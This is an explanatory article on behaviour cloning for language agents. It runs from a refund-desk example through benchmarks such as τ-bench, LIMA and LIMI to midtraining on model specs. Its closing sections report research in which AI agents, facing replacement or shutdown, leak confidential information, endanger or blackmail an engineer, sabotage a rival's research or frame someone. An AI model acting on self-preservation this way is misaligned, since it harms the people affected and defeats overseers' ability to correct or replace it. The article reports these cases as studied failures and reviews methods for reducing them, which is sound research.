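# Limits of behaviour cloning for teaching language agents new skills

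## How a language agent is taught by demonstration

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded examples. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a skill from the behaviour of a person or program that already has it. Engineers who work on language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) mostly call it supervised fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on a smaller set of worked examples.

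A language agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (programs it can start by writing a command) and reading the results. Most such agents learn from demonstrations (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, 2026). This method requires a record of someone doing the task well, but it doesn't require a numerical score for success or practice on real customers.

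### The refund agent

Suppose a shop uses a language agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders, ask customers questions and issue payments. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the $40 kettle arrived nine days earlier, and asks for a photograph. When the customer sends one, the agent refunds the $40 to the customer's card and confirms this in a message.

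*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a working version of such a shop, built for testing agents. It has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's written rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out that the return saves more ($54.04 against $41.64) and do only that.

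The *environment* is everything outside the model that its actions can affect or that sends it information. Here, that includes the order database, the payment system and the customer. The *state*, written *s*, is the situation at a given step. The shop's full state includes every entry in the database, but the agent never sees most of them because it can reach the database only through its tools. For a language agent, *s* therefore usually means the text the model is given, which includes its instructions, its actions so far and their results. An *action*, *a*, is one thing the agent does at one step. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the first test, the instructions allow the agent to either message the customer or call a tool in each turn, but not both. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including everything the environment returned.

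The *policy*, written π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a language agent, the policy is the model itself, and its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, determine those probabilities. After the order lookup, the model might assign probability 0.6 to asking for a photograph, 0.3 to paying at once and 0.1 to refusing. Shops and Yao and colleagues also use "policy" to mean a shop's written terms on returns, so calling those terms "shop rules" avoids confusion.

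Yao and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent told the customer the necessary figures. They point out that an agent can pass this check while breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

### What the training minimises

The demonstrator is the person or stronger model whose behaviour the shop records, and the learner is the model in training. Say that experienced staff handle a few hundred refunds. Cutting their trajectories into steps yields *N* pairs, each made up of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there. Behaviour cloning adjusts the learner's weights, θ, to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

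$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the learner assigns to the recorded action, given the recorded situation. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

Suppose the learner gives probability 0.6 to the demonstrator's request for a photograph. The loss for that step is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The gradient also shrinks. For a simple choice among actions, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the recorded action is proportional to one minus the action's probability, which falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

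A language model writes an action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of the action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out. If an action has two tokens with probabilities 0.75 and 0.8, its probability is 0.6, and its loss (the negative log-probability) is 0.51, the sum of the token losses 0.29 and 0.22.

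Only some tokens in a trajectory count towards the loss. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), the loss covers the agent's reasoning, replies and actions, while user messages and tool results serve only as context. A refund agent trained this way learns to ask for the photograph but not to write the customer's complaint. Because this loss is a sum over tokens, a demonstration with long replies changes the weights more than one with short replies.

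The formula has no term for the demonstrator's reasons or for the outcome. If the learner gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to a differently worded request for the same photograph or to paying a fraudulent claim. The sum also includes only states from the demonstrator's record, so it omits situations that only the learner would get into.

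### Examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

The shop could use the same records without training the model, by pasting one or two past refunds into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Researchers call this in-context learning. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

Putting example trajectories in the prompt can greatly improve an agent's performance. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments. With no example, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 35.1% of the tasks. One fixed, hand-written trajectory raised that to 50.6%, and two trajectories chosen for their relevance to the task raised it to 65.8%, while the average number of steps fell from 21.9 to 11.5. Because the examples stay in the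 prompt at every step, each extra trajectory added around 100,000 tokens of processing per task. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o outscored all but the best of a group of trained agents, but those agents started from a different model, Qwen-2.5-32B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the model.

A fairer comparison gives one model the same material in the prompt and through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this mainly with invented facts and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the training text gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and the questions went from description to name. The model scored close to the maximum with the whole dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. In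 preliminary experiments with a made-up mathematical procedure, which is nearer to a skill, the model also did better with the prompt, especially when there were few examples. But when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the data and added those to the training set, fine-tuning caught up with the prompt and in many cases overtook it.

Other results limit how far this holds. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars and found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. Prompted agents can also copy their examples too closely. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), the models of that time performed significantly worse when one of the two examples in the prompt came from a different kind of task. These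 results don't establish a general ranking of the two methods. Training seems to work best when new cases resemble the recorded ones, as most cases at a refund desk may.

Several of the objections to learning from demonstrations apply whichever way the shop uses its records. One is underspecification, where several rules fit the same demonstrations equally well. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. The pairs fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but the two rules give different answers for the United States. In their experiment, a model had to name the sport associated with a country after seeing eight examples. The larger of two models got about 20% right when the examples fitted several rules and about 60% when they pointed clearly to one.

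The demonstrator must also see what the agent sees, whether the demonstrations are used in a prompt or for training. If a member of staff refused a refund because of a phone call that the record omits, the refusal is equally hard to explain in either case. The argument about accumulating errors applies less directly to prompting. A prompted agent can reach situations that its examples do not cover, but the standard calculations are for a policy whose weights have been fitted to the demonstrator's states. Catastrophic forgetting, or damage to older abilities, is a risk only when the weights change.

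### Whose attempts supply the data

Data are on-policy when they come from the learner's own attempts and off-policy when they come from another policy, as the staff's refund records do. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* treats supervised fine-tuning as a common form of off-policy training, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call it "inherently off-policy" in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*.

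The difference matters because of covariate shift, the gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner reaches when it acts for itself. A learner that has just paid the same refund twice needs to know what to do next, but careful staff don't make that mistake, so they leave no record of how to handle it. On-policy data would include the double payment but not, by themselves, the right response to it. Somebody has to supply a correction, a comment or a score, or the learner has to use what happened next.

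In reinforcement learning, the learner attempts the task and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely.

On-policy training can also work without a reward, and can even start from demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues use one model in two roles. In the first, it sees only the request and writes an answer. In the second, it also has a demonstration in its prompt, and it assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities in the first role towards those in the second. The method depends on the model making good use of the demonstration. In a test of choosing the correct tool call, a demonstration raised the success rate from 42% to 100%, but it answered the same request the model was given, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would apply an example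 to a new case.

### From a van to a web browser

Histories of behaviour cloning, such as the one in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), usually begin with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a human driver. Each image was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver but expected this to be difficult, because the network would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

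Pomerleau carried out the plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove at about four miles an hour while the network trained on the camera image and the driver's current steering direction. After about five minutes, the network could steer on its own at up to 20 miles an hour, including on roads it had not been trained on. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau created such examples by shifting each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the steering direction to match.

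Some thirty years later, OpenAI applied the method to an early language agent. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to copy people who were answering questions with a text-based web browser. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, but that version also used a separate model of human preferences to select the highest-scoring of several answers it produced. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations the first of three steps, followed by training a preference model and then reinforcement learning.

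Strong models now produce much of the demonstration data. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) cites FireAct, AgentTuning and Agent-FLAN, three projects from 2023 and 2024 that collected trajectories from a strong prompted model and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Behaviour cloning also often serves as a warm start, a first round of training that produces a competent agent for reinforcement learning to improve.

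### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what an agent needs, beyond such records, to learn a new skill. Some hold that demonstrations are enough if they are accurate and cover the work. Others say the demonstrator must also watch the agent work and correct the mistakes it makes. A third group says the agent needs explanations and verbal feedback, meaning comments in ordinary language on what it did or should do. A fourth says the agent must learn from its own experience, by acting and then training on what happens, with or without rewards.

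## The case that demonstrations are enough

A shop with good refund records can start training without writing a reward function, because the recorded action is already the target. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, leave rewards out of their demonstrations for this reason. A program can check whether the right amount reached the right card. Writing one that scores tact with an angry customer is much harder, but experienced staff can demonstrate tact without anyone having to define it.

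Behaviour cloning also gets a lot of information from each example. If the agent's messages and tool calls in one refund come to 400 tokens, the loss compares the learner with the demonstrator 400 times, whereas a score at the end of an attempt gives one number for all 400. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) documents training runs on one or a few graphics processors, including many that failed. In one uneventful supervised run of 313 steps, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. This token accuracy overstates what the model can do alone, because it predicts each token after seeing the demonstrator's earlier tokens rather than its own. Verma's reinforcement learning runs were much less steady. In one, the training score held at 0.50 while the model's accuracy fell from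 26.8% to 19.9%.

An agent that learns only from rewards must succeed by chance before it can learn from success. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents that act at random rarely make progress. Kruengkrai and Yoshino therefore began with 42 demonstrations, seven for each of six kinds of chore, and trained a small model on them in about five minutes. The model then practised on its own for 4,000 attempts.

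Defenders of behaviour cloning can also cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, errors in imitating demonstrations need not grow with the length of the task. There is also evidence that what a model learns from fine-tuning can carry over to new cases.

### The skill that is already there

The claim that a *few* demonstrations are enough depends on the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, named by Zhou, Liu and colleagues in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this view, a refund agent has already read many complaints, returns policies and database commands, so the shop's records only have to bring out the right behaviour.

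To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform style. Human judges then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They rated it at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time, although that OpenAI model had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

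In a separate test on a smaller model, the researchers used up to 16 times as many examples and saw no improvement in the model's answers. More varied prompts and better-written example answers did help.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set. The original set had no conversations, and the model trained on it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live chats. After retraining with the added dialogues, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing.

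But LIMA was a test of writing. When someone asked the model to order a pizza, it linked to the Domino's website and explained that it couldn't place the order. An agent has to place the order, notice if the payment fails and decide what to do next. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that good examples take a lot of effort to write, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample often produced a weak answer. With 13 training examples of how to handle harmful requests, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but did worse when the harmful purpose was implicit.

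*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts part of the hypothesis, that much of what changes after pretraining is style, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial. This matters for agents because they have to work out what to do at each step.

### LIMI and its 78 demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents by fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, on 78 trajectories of software development and research work. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. Together they come to about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

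Sixty of the 78 tasks came from the work of developers and researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Four PhD students worked through every task with GPT-5, which did the reasoning and called the tools while the students gave feedback. They repeated each task until an attempt succeeded. The records include errors that GPT-5 made and recovered from, so the learner was trained on some recoveries as well as clean runs.

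The main test was AgencyBench, a set of ten tasks with three to eight parts each, such as building a chat program or comparing two language models statistically. The score averages how many requirements the agent met in its first response, how often it succeeded within three rounds, and how many rounds it had left. LIMI scored 73.5%, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5 before the extra training. Qwen3-235B scored 27.5%, Kimi K2 24.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 11.9%. The comparison leaves out GPT-5, the demonstrator, so it doesn't show how close LIMI came to matching it.

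Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing datasets:

| Training data added to GLM-4.5 | Demonstrations | AgencyBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| AFM web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| AFM code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 |

Two of the datasets made the model worse than it was without extra training. LIMI leads the model trained on 10,000 examples by 25.7 points. Xiao and colleagues report the relative gain, 53.7%, but in one place mistakenly call it percentage points.

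### How close the test was to the training

These results show that the choice of demonstrations can matter far more than their number. They are weaker evidence that 78 demonstrations can produce a generally capable agent, because the test was very close to the training.

Members of the same team built both AgencyBench and SII CLI, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and message format) in which they recorded the demonstrations and ran the test. Many of the research tasks in the training set came from the team's own papers, including one about tracking people's changing mental states and another about finding datasets that fit a description. AgencyBench has a task on each of these subjects. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their user requests with a five-stage browser version of the board game Gomoku, and the same game is the third test task. They don't state whether Gomoku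 was among the 78 training tasks.

Tests from outside the team show a much smaller gain. Across seven scores for customer service, coding and scientific computing, LIMI averages 45.6% inside the SII CLI scaffold and the original GLM-4.5 averages 42.1%. (The published averages, 57.2% and 43.0%, also include AgencyBench.) Without the scaffold, the averages are 50.0% and 48.7%. Using SII CLI lowered GLM-4.5's average by more than six points and LIMI's by about four, so part of what LIMI learned from the demonstrations was probably how to work in that particular software. On the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the closest of these tests to a refund desk, LIMI scored 45.6% inside the scaffold, above the original model's 36.8%, but 49.1% outside it, below the original's 52.6%.

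The starting model matters too. GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it for agent work on large amounts of synthetic data, so the skill that LIMI brought out may not have come from pretraining alone. When Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model, on the same 78 trajectories, its AgencyBench score rose from 17.0% to 34.3% but stayed below the score GLM-4.5 achieved without that training.

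A company that always uses one scaffold and handles similar requests every day could still benefit from training that is specific to its software and work. *AgencyBench* (2026) describes a newer, broader version of the benchmark with 32 scenarios, though all of them are still computer work.

### Why reinforcement learning often begins with copying

Some of the strongest support for demonstrations comes from researchers who go on to use reinforcement learning. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares their rewards. In the version that Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *ImagineAgent*, an attempt with reward *r*ᵢ gets this "advantage":

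$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so training does not favour any attempt over another.

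Suppose an untrained refund agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts. If it makes independent attempts in groups of eight, all eight will fail in about 92% of groups, and the agent will learn nothing from them. If demonstrations first raise the success rate to 30%, about 94% of groups will contain both successes and failures.

Verma ran into this problem twice. The first serious reinforcement learning run used a task that was too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Later, Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. At first its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. Brief training on a few hundred well-formed demonstrations got some attempts to pass, and reinforcement learning then began to work with the same reward function.

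*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a similar use of demonstrations for a model that turns planning and scheduling problems into mathematics. The model's warm start used 1,410 checked demonstrations, including 405 for problems on which the original model's accuracy had been zero.

A model may also stop using its tools when it learns by reward alone. Yuan and colleagues built an agent that identifies what people in a photograph are doing with which objects. It can crop the image, look things up or generate a view of the scene from another angle. In early experiments with reinforcement learning alone, the agent called its tools less and less as training went on. The researchers suspect that the tools' images were too unlike the model's pretraining data. They then added a warm start of about 6,000 worked examples that a larger model had produced and another model had checked.

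On the main benchmark, which measures detection accuracy out of 100, the original model scored 18.47. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 24.54, demonstrations alone to 27.23, and the two together to 36.76. The combined training ran for 1,750 steps, compared with 1,000 for reinforcement learning and 750 for demonstrations, so part of its lead may come from the extra training. But demonstrations alone beat reinforcement learning alone with fewer steps.

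*Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a search agent trained by reward alone stopped searching and guessed the answer. The paper therefore calls a warm start crucial.

The size of the benefit varies across other projects. For an agent that uses chemistry tools, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports that a short warm start helped at least as much as reinforcement learning on its own. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a search agent reached about the same final accuracy with or without a warm start, but without it, training occasionally collapsed and the agent produced garbled tool calls. *MemRetriever* (2026), which presents an agent that searches a long-term memory, uses the warm start to teach the message format and what each tool does, so that reinforcement learning can focus on improving the agent's decisions.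 A model that already produces usable attempts, some right and some wrong, may not need this step, and Verma advises skipping it in that case.

A warm start can also fail to help. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a small model copied a stronger model's solutions to customer-service tasks before reinforcement learning. It then earned a higher reward in training than a model without the warm start, but did no better on new tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model copying habits specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened.

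Demonstrations therefore look useful and often necessary, but not sufficient, since most of these agents improved further with rewards. A medical example is a better argument for training on demonstrations alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that assesses requests for repeat prescriptions. After training on demonstrations, it asked an average of 2.8 questions per case and scored 0.195 on high-risk cases. Further training with two versions of GRPO taught it to gather less information. Its average fell to 1.3 and 1.6 questions, and its high-risk score to 0.032 and 0.043. A refund agent that stopped asking for photographs would be making the same kind of mistake.

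### How far demonstrations go on their own

HALO, the system described in *Training the Orchestrator*, is a good recent example of an agent trained only on demonstrations. It works on planning problems such as logistics and scheduling. A language model first translates each problem into a formal language so that a conventional program can search for a plan, but the translation often contains errors. HALO uses the error messages to choose which of 21 repair routines to run next. Earlier systems used a large commercial model to make this choice at every step.

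HALO consists of a small model and three fixed rules for easy cases. The model learned from roughly 12,000 to 15,000 choices made by GPT-5-mini, all from attempts that ended in a plan an automatic checker had accepted. Across 11 kinds of planning problem, HALO matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate and came within three percentage points of Gemini-3-Flash, a stronger model. Making these choices cost $0.004 per task with HALO, compared with $0.18 with GPT-5-mini.

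A copy can outdo its demonstrator in this way because it is trained only on the demonstrator's successes. But the checker that picks out those successes does much the same job as a reward. Kruengkrai and Yoshino show this for an agent that gets a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. Their reinforcement learning method multiplies the log-probability of each action by the reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is 1 at every step, so maximising the result is the same as minimising the behaviour cloning loss on that attempt. The only difference is whether the attempts come from the demonstrator or the learner. HALO is therefore strong evidence that copying can work, but it doesn't show that developers can do without a measure of success. HALO also chooses from a fixed list of 21 options, which is a much narrower job than writing to customers.

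However, every model tested in *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to find details in images, lost accuracy after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The researchers then tried a gentler method on one of the models, with fewer passes through the data and the later turns of long trajectories left out of the training loss. That model scored 39.84, almost the same as the 40.07 it had scored before any agent training.

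### What a demonstration leaves out

Verma, who favours reinforcement learning where a program can check the result, still recommends imitation for teaching a format, a tone or a fixed procedure. Imitation is also the better choice when the demonstrations are better than anything the model would reach by itself. Verma's own results give some support to the idea that later training, even with rewards, mostly brings out existing skill. In one comparison, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

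Defenders have to concede that imitation can reach, in Verma's words, "anything you can demonstrate" but not what "you can only judge". A good search agent searches again when its first results are thin, but what counts as thin depends on the question, the results and the information the model already has. Demonstrators can show many cases of searching again, but not every one, and the records may not include what made each decision right. For example, when an experienced member of staff asks for a photograph of a cracked $40 kettle, the record includes the request, but the model may have no way to determine whether the reason was the price, the type of damage or something in the customer's message.

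## Why a few examples do not settle what is acceptable

The decision to pay is even easier to misread than the request for a photograph. Suppose the shop trains its agent only on refunds that staff granted, and each was for a damaged item costing less than $50. At least three rules fit every record: refund if the item is damaged, refund if it costs less than $50, and refund only if both are true. These rules give different answers for other requests, such as a refund for a damaged item that costs $80, and the demonstrations don't show which rule is right.

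| Request | Refund if damaged | Refund if under $50 | Refund only if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, $40 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Damaged, $80 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Undamaged, $30 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Undamaged, $80 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that learned the second rule would refund any customer who changed their mind about a mug, while one that learned the third would refuse to refund a customer whose $400 television arrived smashed.

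### More examples of the same kind

Bayes' rule gives the way an ideal learner should revise its beliefs when it gets new evidence. For two candidate rules, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and a set of demonstrations, *D*, it is:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds between the rules before any demonstrations. The second compares how probable the demonstrated actions are under each rule. All three rules require the agent to refund a damaged $40 kettle, so each gives that action a probability of 1 and the second fraction is 1. Even a thousand such refunds would leave the odds unchanged.

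Suppose the learner first gives the three rules probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. These probabilities don't change, however many cheap, damaged items the staff refund. Then the learner sees staff refuse a refund for an undamaged $30 item. The second rule required a refund, so its probability drops to 0, and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The odds between those two are still five to three, because both rules required a refusal. A refund for a damaged $80 blender would rule out the third rule.

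Staff make mistakes, so real evidence is less decisive. If they break their own rule 5% of the time, one refusal of the $30 item divides the odds of the second rule against either of the others by 19, and two refusals divide them by 361. More refunds for cheap, damaged items still don't help distinguish the rules, since each refund has a probability of 0.95 under all three.

A learner could infer more by considering how the records were produced. If staff refunded all damaged goods and half of those goods cost more than $50, the chance that 20 randomly chosen refunds would all be for cheaper items is about one in a million. Such a sample would be strong evidence that price mattered. But the behaviour cloning loss has no term for which situations appear in the records, so it doesn't reward the learner for noticing the pattern.

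Fine-tuning a neural network differs from applying Bayes' rule, but it has the same problem. All three rules can bring the loss on these payment decisions to zero, so the loss can't determine which one the model learns. That depends on the model's state before fine-tuning and on the details of the training. The best argument that a few demonstrations are enough is that pretraining largely determines how likely each rule is at the start. A model trained on thousands of returns policies probably starts with a bias towards rules that give damage more weight than price.

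The reply is weaker for a shop with unusual rules, and the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of facts they can depend on. If a decision might depend on five yes-or-no facts (damage, price, a photograph, an earlier claim and a missed deadline), there are 32 kinds of request, and records of one kind don't show how to decide the other 31. This assumes the record contains the deciding fact, but the demonstrator may have known something the agent can't see.

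### Copying the slips

Demonstrations can also leave it unclear which actions the demonstrator meant to take. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied agents that did chores in a simulated home by following a conversation with a human partner. The people who recorded the demonstrations often fidgeted, and in about 25% of the training examples they put an object down and picked the same one up again.

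An agent trained by behaviour cloning did this in 47% of its tasks in unfamiliar rooms. It sometimes got stuck and repeated a useless action ten times or more. If the people it learned from had been exploring the room, the agent copied their movements without exploring. A second system, which planned in larger steps, never put an object down only to pick it up again, but the two systems differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of cloning.

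A slip in a demonstration is a recorded action like any other, so a model that makes slips as often as the demonstrators gets a lower loss than one that makes none. The experiment predates today's language agents, which are probably much better at inferring what people are trying to do.

### Setting the odds before the demonstrations

If demonstrations fit two different rules, a developer can try to make the model favour one of them before training it on the demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. The researchers used a language model to write many documents discussing a spec and the reasons behind it, then trained their models on these documents before fine-tuning them on demonstrations.

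In their simplest experiment, the researchers used demonstration conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things or simply like those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for America. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on the cheese conversations.

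The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Neither subject appeared in the cheese conversations. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

The released pro-America collection, also titled *Model Spec Midtraining*, contains 6,400 documents, written as product reviews, podcast transcripts, audit reports and a newsletter for cheese importers. They call the assistant Llama and describe its behaviour and its reasons explicitly and repeatedly. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can choose between two readings of the same demonstrations, though it used a great deal of explanatory text to do so.

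The effect is also unreliable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. For each model and each of the two values, they checked whether documents and demonstrations together did more than the sum of their separate effects. They found a clear extra effect in six of the 12 cases, a marginal one in one case and none in the other five. With Llama, the extra effect appeared for America but not for affordability. They trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

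### From cheese to conduct

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining improves an agent's conduct. They used scenarios about *agentic misalignment*, which is when an agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In these scenarios, the agent handles a company's email and reads there that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee.

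The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or email. Much of the method's appeal is that the demonstrations were so unlike the test. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The baseline in the table is fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone, with the assistant's reasoning written out.

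| Model | Misaligned before training (%) | After demonstrations alone (%) | After documents and demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got similar figures for the last column, 3% and 11%. These results are much better supported than the ones about cheese.

Demonstrations alone may be enough if there are many of them. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size, and models trained with them needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well. But on Qwen3-32B, the baseline without the documents caught up once it had enough demonstrations. Both methods then came close to zero misalignment, so the test was too easy to separate them. In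 that case, the documents reduced the number of demonstrations needed but did not improve the final result.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from giving reasons. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules. After training with the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. More detail therefore helped, but explanations of about the same length helped more.

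### A few contrasting cases

The refund calculation suggests that one example on which the rules differ should be more informative than any number on which they agree. Baines and colleagues tested a similar idea in an invented trading world where an AI clerk assigns voyages to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work that year, or choose the cheapest crew.

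Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens, including documents about clerks who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where these were different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about cost-cutting clerks and the same demonstrations chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

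Next they replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, 164 charter-following examples cut the second model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking an agent which rule it follows may therefore not reveal that its rule has changed.

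For the shop, a few carefully chosen examples of refusals and expensive refunds could clarify what is acceptable when thousands of similar records do not, but a few carelessly chosen ones could undo what the agent learned from a long explanation.

Explanations also only partly taught the models rules that no example demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 27B, a smaller model.

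### Correct actions with and without reasons

Demonstrations can include explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In three tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across these tests.

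The team first fine-tuned the model on examples of its own good behaviour. They generated scenarios similar to the tests, recorded the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved correctly, totalling 30 million tokens. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although every example showed an assistant declining to misbehave in a very similar situation.

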